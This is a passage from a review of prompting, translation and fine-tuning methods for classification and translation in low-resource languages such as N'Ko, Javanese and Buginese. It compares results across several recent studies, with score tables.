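How much these sentences distract the model probably depends on the task. If the input is a news item about an election, a similar sentence is likely to be about politics too, so its English translation suggests the right topic. But a sentence similar to "The food is tasty" may well be "The food is terrible", which has the opposite sentiment. This would explain why query alignment helped with African news topics and hurt Indonesian sentiment analysis, although the Indonesian scores were already around 60 and had less room to rise.

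### Prompt format

The team also tried to make the alignment text less disruptive. They started from a theory of in-context learning in which the model infers the kind of text from the examples, then continues in the same way. The alignment text breaks that pattern because it puts a sentence about translations after the examples and before the question.

One remedy was to move the alignment text in front of the examples, so that the examples led straight into the question. Another was to lay out the whole prompt as a table, with the same columns in every row. The table is the most consistent format, but it needs translated sentences that also have labels. When those labels are missing, the researchers have to fill the column with ones that may be wrong.

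More consistent formats slightly improved results in the higher-resource languages. In the low-resource languages, Cahyawijaya and colleagues found no clear trend for either model. They conclude that a more consistent prompt format cannot make up for a model's very limited ability in a language.

### Newer models and rarer scripts

XGLM and BLOOM were already old in 2024, and neither had gone through instruction tuning. Newer models can still benefit from query alignment. In *Exploring The Effectiveness of In-Context Methods in Human-Aligned Large Language Models*, Prathama, Purwarianti and Cahyawijaya (2025) report gains of up to 6.1% with two of them. Li, Zhao and Scarton (2025) ran the most detailed independent test in *It's All About In-Context Learning! Teaching Extremely Low-Resource Languages to LLMs*. They used three instruction-tuned models with 2 to 7 billion parameters: DeepSeek,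 LLaMA-3.2 and Gemma-2.

They chose 20 languages that these models handle badly. Their measure, information parity, compares how well a model predicts a text with how well it predicts the English translation. N'Ko, a West African language with its own script, scored about 0.16, so it was roughly six times harder for the models to predict than English. Five of the languages use rare scripts, and the other fifteen use Latin, Arabic or Cyrillic letters.

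The main task was to sort sentences into seven topics, where always choosing the most common topic gives an accuracy of 0.25. For query alignment, also called sentence-level alignment, the team added one translated sentence, without its topic label, to the prompt. They chose the sentence at random or with BM25, a search formula that scores sentences by the words they share and gives rare words more weight. BM25 needs no encoder, so it works in any script.

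When a model's initial accuracy was below 0.3, adding one similar sentence to the prompt raised it by more than 0.22 on average. When initial accuracy was above 0.3, the average gain was under 0.07. The table gives DeepSeek's accuracy in eight of the languages. The last two columns show results with labelled examples in the target language and with fine-tuning on about 700 such examples.

| Language | Question only | Random pair | Similar pair | Labelled examples | Fine-tuned |
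|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N'Ko (own script) | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Santali (Ol Chiki) | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Tamasheq (Tifinagh) | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Tigrinya (Ge'ez) | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Dzongkha (Tibetan) | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Luo (Latin) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Kazakh (Cyrillic) | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
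| Urdu (Arabic) | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

DeepSeek's results are the safest to use because, in the full results, LLaMA-3.2 and Gemma-2 have identical figures for similar sentences in all 20 languages, which is probably a copying error. DeepSeek alone gives nearly the same averages, 0.23 and 0.07, so the main finding still holds.

Random sentences lowered DeepSeek's accuracy in 13 of the 20 languages and LLaMA's in 17. LLaMA's accuracy in Urdu fell from 0.62 to 0.28. Li and colleagues conclude that the method depends on the added sentence being similar to the question.

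It is less clear that the models learned anything about the languages. A sentence that shares rare words with the question often shares its topic, and a model could get the right answer by reading only the English translation. A random sentence would then mislead the model, as happened here. One control would be to measure how often the retrieved sentence has the same topic as the question. If that proportion is close to 0.45, the models may have learned no N'Ko or Santali.

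Adding more pairs, up to five, did not consistently help. Languages that the tokenizer splits into many small pieces were the least likely to benefit.

### Word lists, labelled examples and fine-tuning

Li and colleagues also gave the model an English translation of every word in the question. This raised DeepSeek's accuracy in 19 of the 20 languages. In Dzongkha, it reached 0.62, compared with 0.28 when the prompt included a similar sentence instead. LLaMA-3.2 was more sensitive to the quality of the translations, and poor ones lowered its accuracy in Wolof from 0.44 to 0.34.

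Most of the word lists came from NLLB, so this method needed a translation system that already covered the language. NLLB could not supply usable lists for N'Ko, Santali or Minangkabau in Arabic script, so the team built those by matching words between the test sentences and their correct English translations. The scores for these three are high, but the prompts contained much of the correct translation, and the team excludes these scores when comparing methods.

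Labelled examples in the target language usually worked better than alignment when a model's accuracy was already above 0.45, and usually worse when it was not. Adding English translations to the labelled examples had mixed effects. The order of the prompt could matter more. With one labelled and translated N'Ko example, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.42 when the task description came after the example instead of before it.

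Fine-tuning was the best method for most languages in common scripts, beating the best prompt by about 0.1 on average. It did poorly in several of the rare scripts, where the models quickly overfitted, learning the training sentences without getting better at new ones. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the tokenizer. DeepSeek's tokenizer breaks Santali into almost as many tokens as bytes, the units in which a computer stores text, so the model has few larger pieces to learn from.

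They advise against fine-tuning for unseen scripts and suggest paying for a small set of translated sentences instead. This advice suits N'Ko and Tamasheq and, for two of the three models, Santali. Dzongkha is a clear exception, since fine-tuning brought all three models to between 0.50 and 0.68, compared with 0.25 to 0.28 when using a similar sentence in the prompt.

Sentence-level alignment also helped less on a harder task. The team tested LLaMA-3.2 on multiple-choice reading comprehension in 11 of the languages, adding three similar passages and their translations to the prompt. Accuracy rose in six languages and fell in five, for an average gain of 0.004. A passage on a similar subject can suggest the topic of a text, but it rarely contains the answer to a question about that text.

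## Choosing between examples, translation and tuning

Query alignment needs only translated sentences. Other prompting methods can do better, but they need labelled examples, a translation system or both. Cahyawijaya and colleagues compared these methods in the same 2024 experiments, using three examples in each prompt and a 1.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB as the translator. The table gives XGLM's weighted F1 for news topics in Amharic, news topics averaged across all nine African languages in that test, and sentiment in Javanese.

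| Method | What it needs | Amharic topics | African average | Javanese sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | Nothing | 17.62 | 39.7 | 62.9 |
| Random same-language examples | Labelled data in the language | 20.36 | 51.9 | 60.9 |
| Similar same-language examples | The same, plus a sentence encoder | 60.75 | 64.5 | 60.8 |
| Random English examples | Labelled English data | 24.11 | 53.5 | 61.7 |
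| Similar English examples | The same, plus a sentence encoder | 55.18 | 56.8 | 62.8 |
| Translate-test | A translation system | 62.88 | 48.3 | 71.3 |
| Translation plus similar English examples | A translation system, labelled English data and an encoder | 81.40 | 71.4 | 68.4 |

XGLM had no Amharic in its training data, so random Amharic examples barely help it. If the seven topics are equally common, three random examples include one on the right topic about 37% of the time. Similar articles usually share a topic, so when the examples are chosen for similarity, a model can score well by copying the most common label among them. The encoder that finds these examples is a version of XLM-R, which was trained on Amharic. Much of the jump from 20.36 to 60.75 may therefore come from the encoder's training. Translation lets XGLM work in English, and adding similar English examples raises its score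 to 81.40.

Choosing similar same-language examples instead of random ones gained 40 points in Amharic, compared with an average of 12.6 across the nine African languages. In Javanese, examples didn't help XGLM, and translation worked better without them. BLOOM's score, however, rose from 69.0 on Javanese questions alone to 73.9 with translation and 79.0 with both translation and examples.

### Why similarity search is weaker here

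The search for similar examples uses the same sentence encoder as query alignment, so it is also less reliable in languages that were rare in the encoder's training data. Searching for English examples is harder, because the encoder must also place a Hausa sentence, for instance, near English sentences with the same meaning. Cahyawijaya and colleagues tested this in 26 languages, using sentence pairs of which half were true translations and half were mismatched. The encoder's scores were generally worse at distinguishing the two in lower-resource languages.

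The African results show this effect. In the eight languages other than Amharic, XGLM averaged 57.0 with similar English examples and 57.1 with random ones. BLOOM did slightly worse with the similar ones. Similar same-language examples still beat random ones by 9 points in those languages. On African news, similar English examples scored almost 8 points below similar same-language ones, though the authors conclude that the two work about equally well.

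The team also tried using translated sentence pairs to find examples. The program looked for an Amharic sentence similar to the question, then used its English translation to search the labelled English data. This did about as well as using no examples. The team blames the small number of translated pairs and errors that build up over the two steps.

### The four recommendations

The paper's advice depends on what is available:

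- With a good translation system and labelled English data, translate the question and add English examples.
- With labelled data but no translation system, use examples, in the target language if they exist and otherwise in English.
- With a translation system but no labelled data, translate the question and ask it without examples.
- With neither, use query alignment.

Cahyawijaya and colleagues don't say how good a translation system has to be. They compared each language's results with NLLB's chrF++ score, which measures how many character and word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. For translate-test, the correlation was 0.42 with XGLM and 0.25 with BLOOM. With examples added, it fell to 0.10 and 0.24. These figures combine four tests of different difficulty, so they are a poor guide to the effect of translation quality. For example, NLLB translates Xhosa much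 better than Yoruba, but XGLM with translation and examples scored lower in Xhosa (65.7) than in Yoruba (74.6).

Translation also doesn't help enough when the model fails at the task in English. On AmericasNLI, models given translated questions without examples scored about the same as always choosing the same answer. The authors add that translation may work less well for culturally specific tasks, which they did not test.

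### Results with chat models

Prathama and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 with Cohere's Aya Expanse (8 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (7 billion), both trained to follow instructions and match human preferences. They covered 20 languages, from Russian and Chinese to Javanese, Sundanese and Nigerian Fulfulde. The models sorted sentences into seven topics and answered a sample of 200 multiple-choice reading questions. The table gives average scores over the 20 languages.

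| Method | Aya, topics | Qwen, topics | Aya, reading | Qwen, reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 37.7 | 60.9 | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| Query alignment | 8.1 | 62.4 | 45.2 | 65.6 |
| Same-language examples | 80.1 | 80.9 | 64.7 | 67.8 |
| Same-language examples plus alignment | 77.6 | 78.6 | 66.6 | 68.5 |
| English examples | 78.5 | 79.0 | 65.5 | 68.8 |
| English examples plus alignment | 76.3 | 77.1 | 66.3 | 68.8 |
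| Translate-test | 75.0 | 73.6 | 61.9 | 64.8 |
| Translation plus examples | 87.1 | 87.0 | 67.0 | 68.2 |

For topics, translation plus examples again worked best, which supports the first recommendation. It brought Javanese and Sundanese scores to between 86 and 90 with both models. For reading, the effect of translation depended on the language, which the averages don't show. Translating the question lowered Qwen's score in Chinese from 89 to 65 but raised it in Sundanese from 42 to 58.5. Translation loses some of the meaning, so it is worth using only when the model reads the original badly.

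Aya's score of 8.1 with alignment is largely a matter of formatting. Chat models expect a conversation divided into turns, so the team presented each example as a user's message and its label as the model's reply. They also tried plain text, as in 2024, and plain text placed inside a single user turn. These are Aya's average topic scores in five of the languages:

| Prompt | Plain text | Separate chat turns | Everything in one user turn |
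|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 69.8 | 41.0 | 41.0 |
| Query alignment | 71.1 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Same-language examples | 77.7 | 81.2 | 18.3 |

The same examples led to a score of 81.2 or 18.3 depending on how the team arranged them. The scoring method may exaggerate this gap, because the researchers compared the probabilities of the bare labels. A chat model may be more likely to begin its reply with a full sentence, which makes every label improbable. In plain text, query alignment raised Qwen's topic average in these languages from 63.8 to 72.8, a much better result than in the main table, but it lowered Qwen's reading scores.

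Similar examples still beat random and fixed ones. The largest advantage over fixed examples was a relative gain of 31.42%, when Aya's score for Igbo topics with English examples rose from 34.2 to 44.9. Across the six languages tested, choosing similar English examples instead of random ones raised Aya's score by an average of 6.6 points, but by less than 1 point after translation. A team that already has a translation system could therefore skip the similarity search with little loss in score.

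### English examples or a related language

In 2024, Cahyawijaya and colleagues tested BLOOM on the Indonesian local languages and found that English examples usually worked better than Indonesian ones. Prathama and colleagues found the opposite in 2025. They replaced English examples with Indonesian ones for Javanese and Sundanese, Russian ones for Ukrainian and Macedonian, and Hindi ones for Urdu and Sindhi. The related language did worse than English in only 3 of 24 comparisons and scored about 2.8 points higher on average.

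The headline gain of 21.98% is again relative. It comes from Javanese reading, where Aya's score rose from 45.5 to 55.5, or 20 more correct answers out of 200. The Sundanese result for the same model and task is unclear. Aya scored 47 with Indonesian examples, but its score with English examples is 48 in this comparison and 38 in the paper's main results.

The table of topic scores also seems to compare accuracy for related languages with F1 for English. The scores for related languages are all multiples of 1/204, as accuracy would be on a test of 204 sentences, but the English scores are not. The two measures are usually close when a model uses all the labels, so the gains of about 7 points for Javanese are probably real, but the smallest differences mean little.

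Several differences could explain the conflict. The 2024 team changed the language of the whole prompt, including the instructions, while the 2025 team describes changing only the examples and the translated sentences. BLOOM may follow English instructions better even if Indonesian examples help it. Aya and Qwen also read Indonesian well, scoring 80.5 and 84.5 on the reading test with Indonesian examples. The 2024 study tested sentiment, while the 2025 study tested topics and reading, and only Javanese and Sundanese appear in both. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

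The benefit may also come partly from using any language besides English. In *Blessing of Multilinguality*, Tu, Xue and Shi (2025) tested eight models on mathematics, common sense and word meaning, giving them the same examples in different languages. In the low-resource languages, examples in a mixture of widely used languages beat English ones in 18 of 24 comparisons. Even adding irrelevant non-English sentences to English examples helped somewhat. Examples in the language of the question beat the mixture in 22 of 24 comparisons.

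This can't be the whole explanation, though. Prathama's team also tried Arabic examples for Urdu and Sindhi, which use forms of the Arabic script but are related to Hindi. The Arabic examples did worse than English ones in all four reading comparisons.

### Tuning compared with prompting

None of the four recommendations involves training. Toukmaji and Flanigan (2025), in *Prompt, Translate, Fine-Tune, Re-Initialize, or Instruction-Tune?*, compared prompting and translation with three kinds of tuning in Hausa, Luganda, Kinyarwanda, Burmese and Thai. They tested three mainly English models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters, on seven tasks. The first kind of tuning continued training on plain text in the new language, the second did the same after giving the model a new tokenizer for that language, and the third used machine-translated instructions.

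Prompting and translation beat tuning in nearly all cases, and neither was clearly better than the other. To find out why, the researchers counted how often each model answered in the format shown in the examples. The tuned models did so less often, which the researchers attribute to catastrophic forgetting. The tuned models were also worse at predicting text in the new language. Training on a language should normally improve those predictions, so the training itself may have gone badly.

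The study gives good reason to be cautious about simple tuning, but it is weaker evidence about InstructAlign. The three methods, as described, used only data in the new language, and InstructAlign also did poorly on its old languages when trained without replay.

### Thousands of examples in the prompt

Newer models accept much longer prompts, which can hold an entire small dataset. In *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation*, Lu, Jhajj and colleagues (2026) used up to 1,000 translated sentences to help models translate between English and ten very low-resource languages. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, going from no examples to 1,000 raised chrF++ by 3.7 to 35.6 points when translating out of English. Gains into English were smaller. Two open models sometimes failed with 500 or more examples.

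Choosing the examples well reduces the number needed. With BM25, 50 retrieved examples matched 250 random ones, at about 40 chrF++ on average. The search compares the English text to be translated with the English side of the example collection, so it avoids the weakness of sentence encoders in low-resource languages.

Lu's team also fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 27B on all 1,012 available sentence pairs for Efik, a Nigerian language. The tuned model scored 27.3 without examples, about the same as the original model with 10 retrieved examples. With 250 examples, the tuned model scored 30.1, so the two methods can complement each other. However, Gemini scored 33.5 with five examples and no tuning.

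Smaller models gain less from long prompts. Salim, Carlin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Many-Shot Translation*, gave two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters up to a million tokens of material in Javanese or Sundanese. Most of the improvement came within the first 16,000 to 65,000 tokens, and quality fell near the maximum length. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the two models, had a best English-to-Javanese score of 32.5 out of 100, compared with 29.8 without examples.

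Lu's team took their examples from the same collection as the test sentences, and found that Bible verses helped less. Salim's team deliberately used examples from other sources, which is closer to what a speaker of a small language would have. In Salim's study, pairing the Javanese sentences with Indonesian ones gave Qwen a best score of 32.4, practically the same as pairing them with English.

### What current models can do without help

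The strongest current models have largely made these methods unnecessary for simple classification. Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues (2026), in *Does System One Transfer?*, tested these models on NusaX and NusaTranslation with instructions but no examples or translation. The scores below are macro-F1, which gives every class equal weight, on a scale of 0 to 100. They cover 12 languages in NusaX, including Indonesian and English, and 7 in NusaTranslation.

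| Model | NusaX sentiment | NusaTranslation sentiment | NusaTranslation emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.0 | 87.7 | 77.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 86.7 | 86.6 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78.4 | 82.1 | 66.0 |
| Jev | 78.3 | 78.3 | 64.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.9 | 75.0 | 62.7 |
| IndoBERT, trained on the task | 80.7 | 82.4 | 65.9 |

BLOOM needed translation and examples to reach 79.0 on NusaTranslation sentiment in Javanese. Opus averages 87.7 over seven languages without translation or examples. The comparison is rough, partly because the 2024 team also let BLOOM answer "neutral", while the newer test has only two labels. Opus and GPT-6 Sol also beat IndoBERT, a small Indonesian model that the researchers trained on 500 to 3,400 labelled sentences per language. NusaX has been public since 2022, so the newer models may have seen some of it in training.

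A model can have a high average score and still do badly in one language. The paper gives separate NusaX scores for Jev, a cheap commercial model that returns only a label and a probability. Jev scored 87.1 in Javanese, 85.4 in Minangkabau and 85.3 in Sundanese, but 51.4 in Buginese. Opus could average 89 with scores of 92 in eleven languages and 56 in Buginese.

Translation now helps mainly with languages that the model reads badly. Fadli and colleagues used a small version of NLLB to translate the sentences into Indonesian for Jev, which lowered accuracy in 6 of 13 cases. In Buginese it raised accuracy by 11.7 points, even though NLLB's translations from Buginese were the worst of all. Giving Jev the original Indonesian sentences, which native speakers had translated into Buginese, raised it by 37.2 points. The first recommendation from 2024 therefore needs another condition, which is to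 check before translating that the model reads the language badly.

Labelled data is also most useful in Buginese. A simple classifier based on word counts needed only 25 labelled Buginese sentences to match Jev. In the other nine regional languages of NusaX, 500 labelled sentences were not enough to match it reliably. Cost is another reason to keep the older methods, since Opus costs around $10 per thousand decisions and Jev costs less than two cents.

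Writing is harder than classification. In *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies*, Sinanta, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) had native speakers rate the fluency of text from 1 to 5. The text came from Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, which are smaller and cheaper than Opus. Given only a topic, the models averaged 4.95 for 15-word sentences in Indonesian, 4.24 in Javanese and 3.56 in Minangkabau. About a quarter of the words in their Javanese texts, and 37% in Minangkabau, were missing from the researchers' dictionaries, often a sign that a model has switched to another language.

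Three example sentences raised the Minangkabau rating to 3.79, and adding 300 candidate words from a dictionary raised it to 4.02. In Javanese, the same additions lowered the rating to 4.13 and then to 3.73. The two Javanese raters often disagreed, so small differences in their ratings are uncertain. Still, the word list seems to help most in languages where the model is least proficient.
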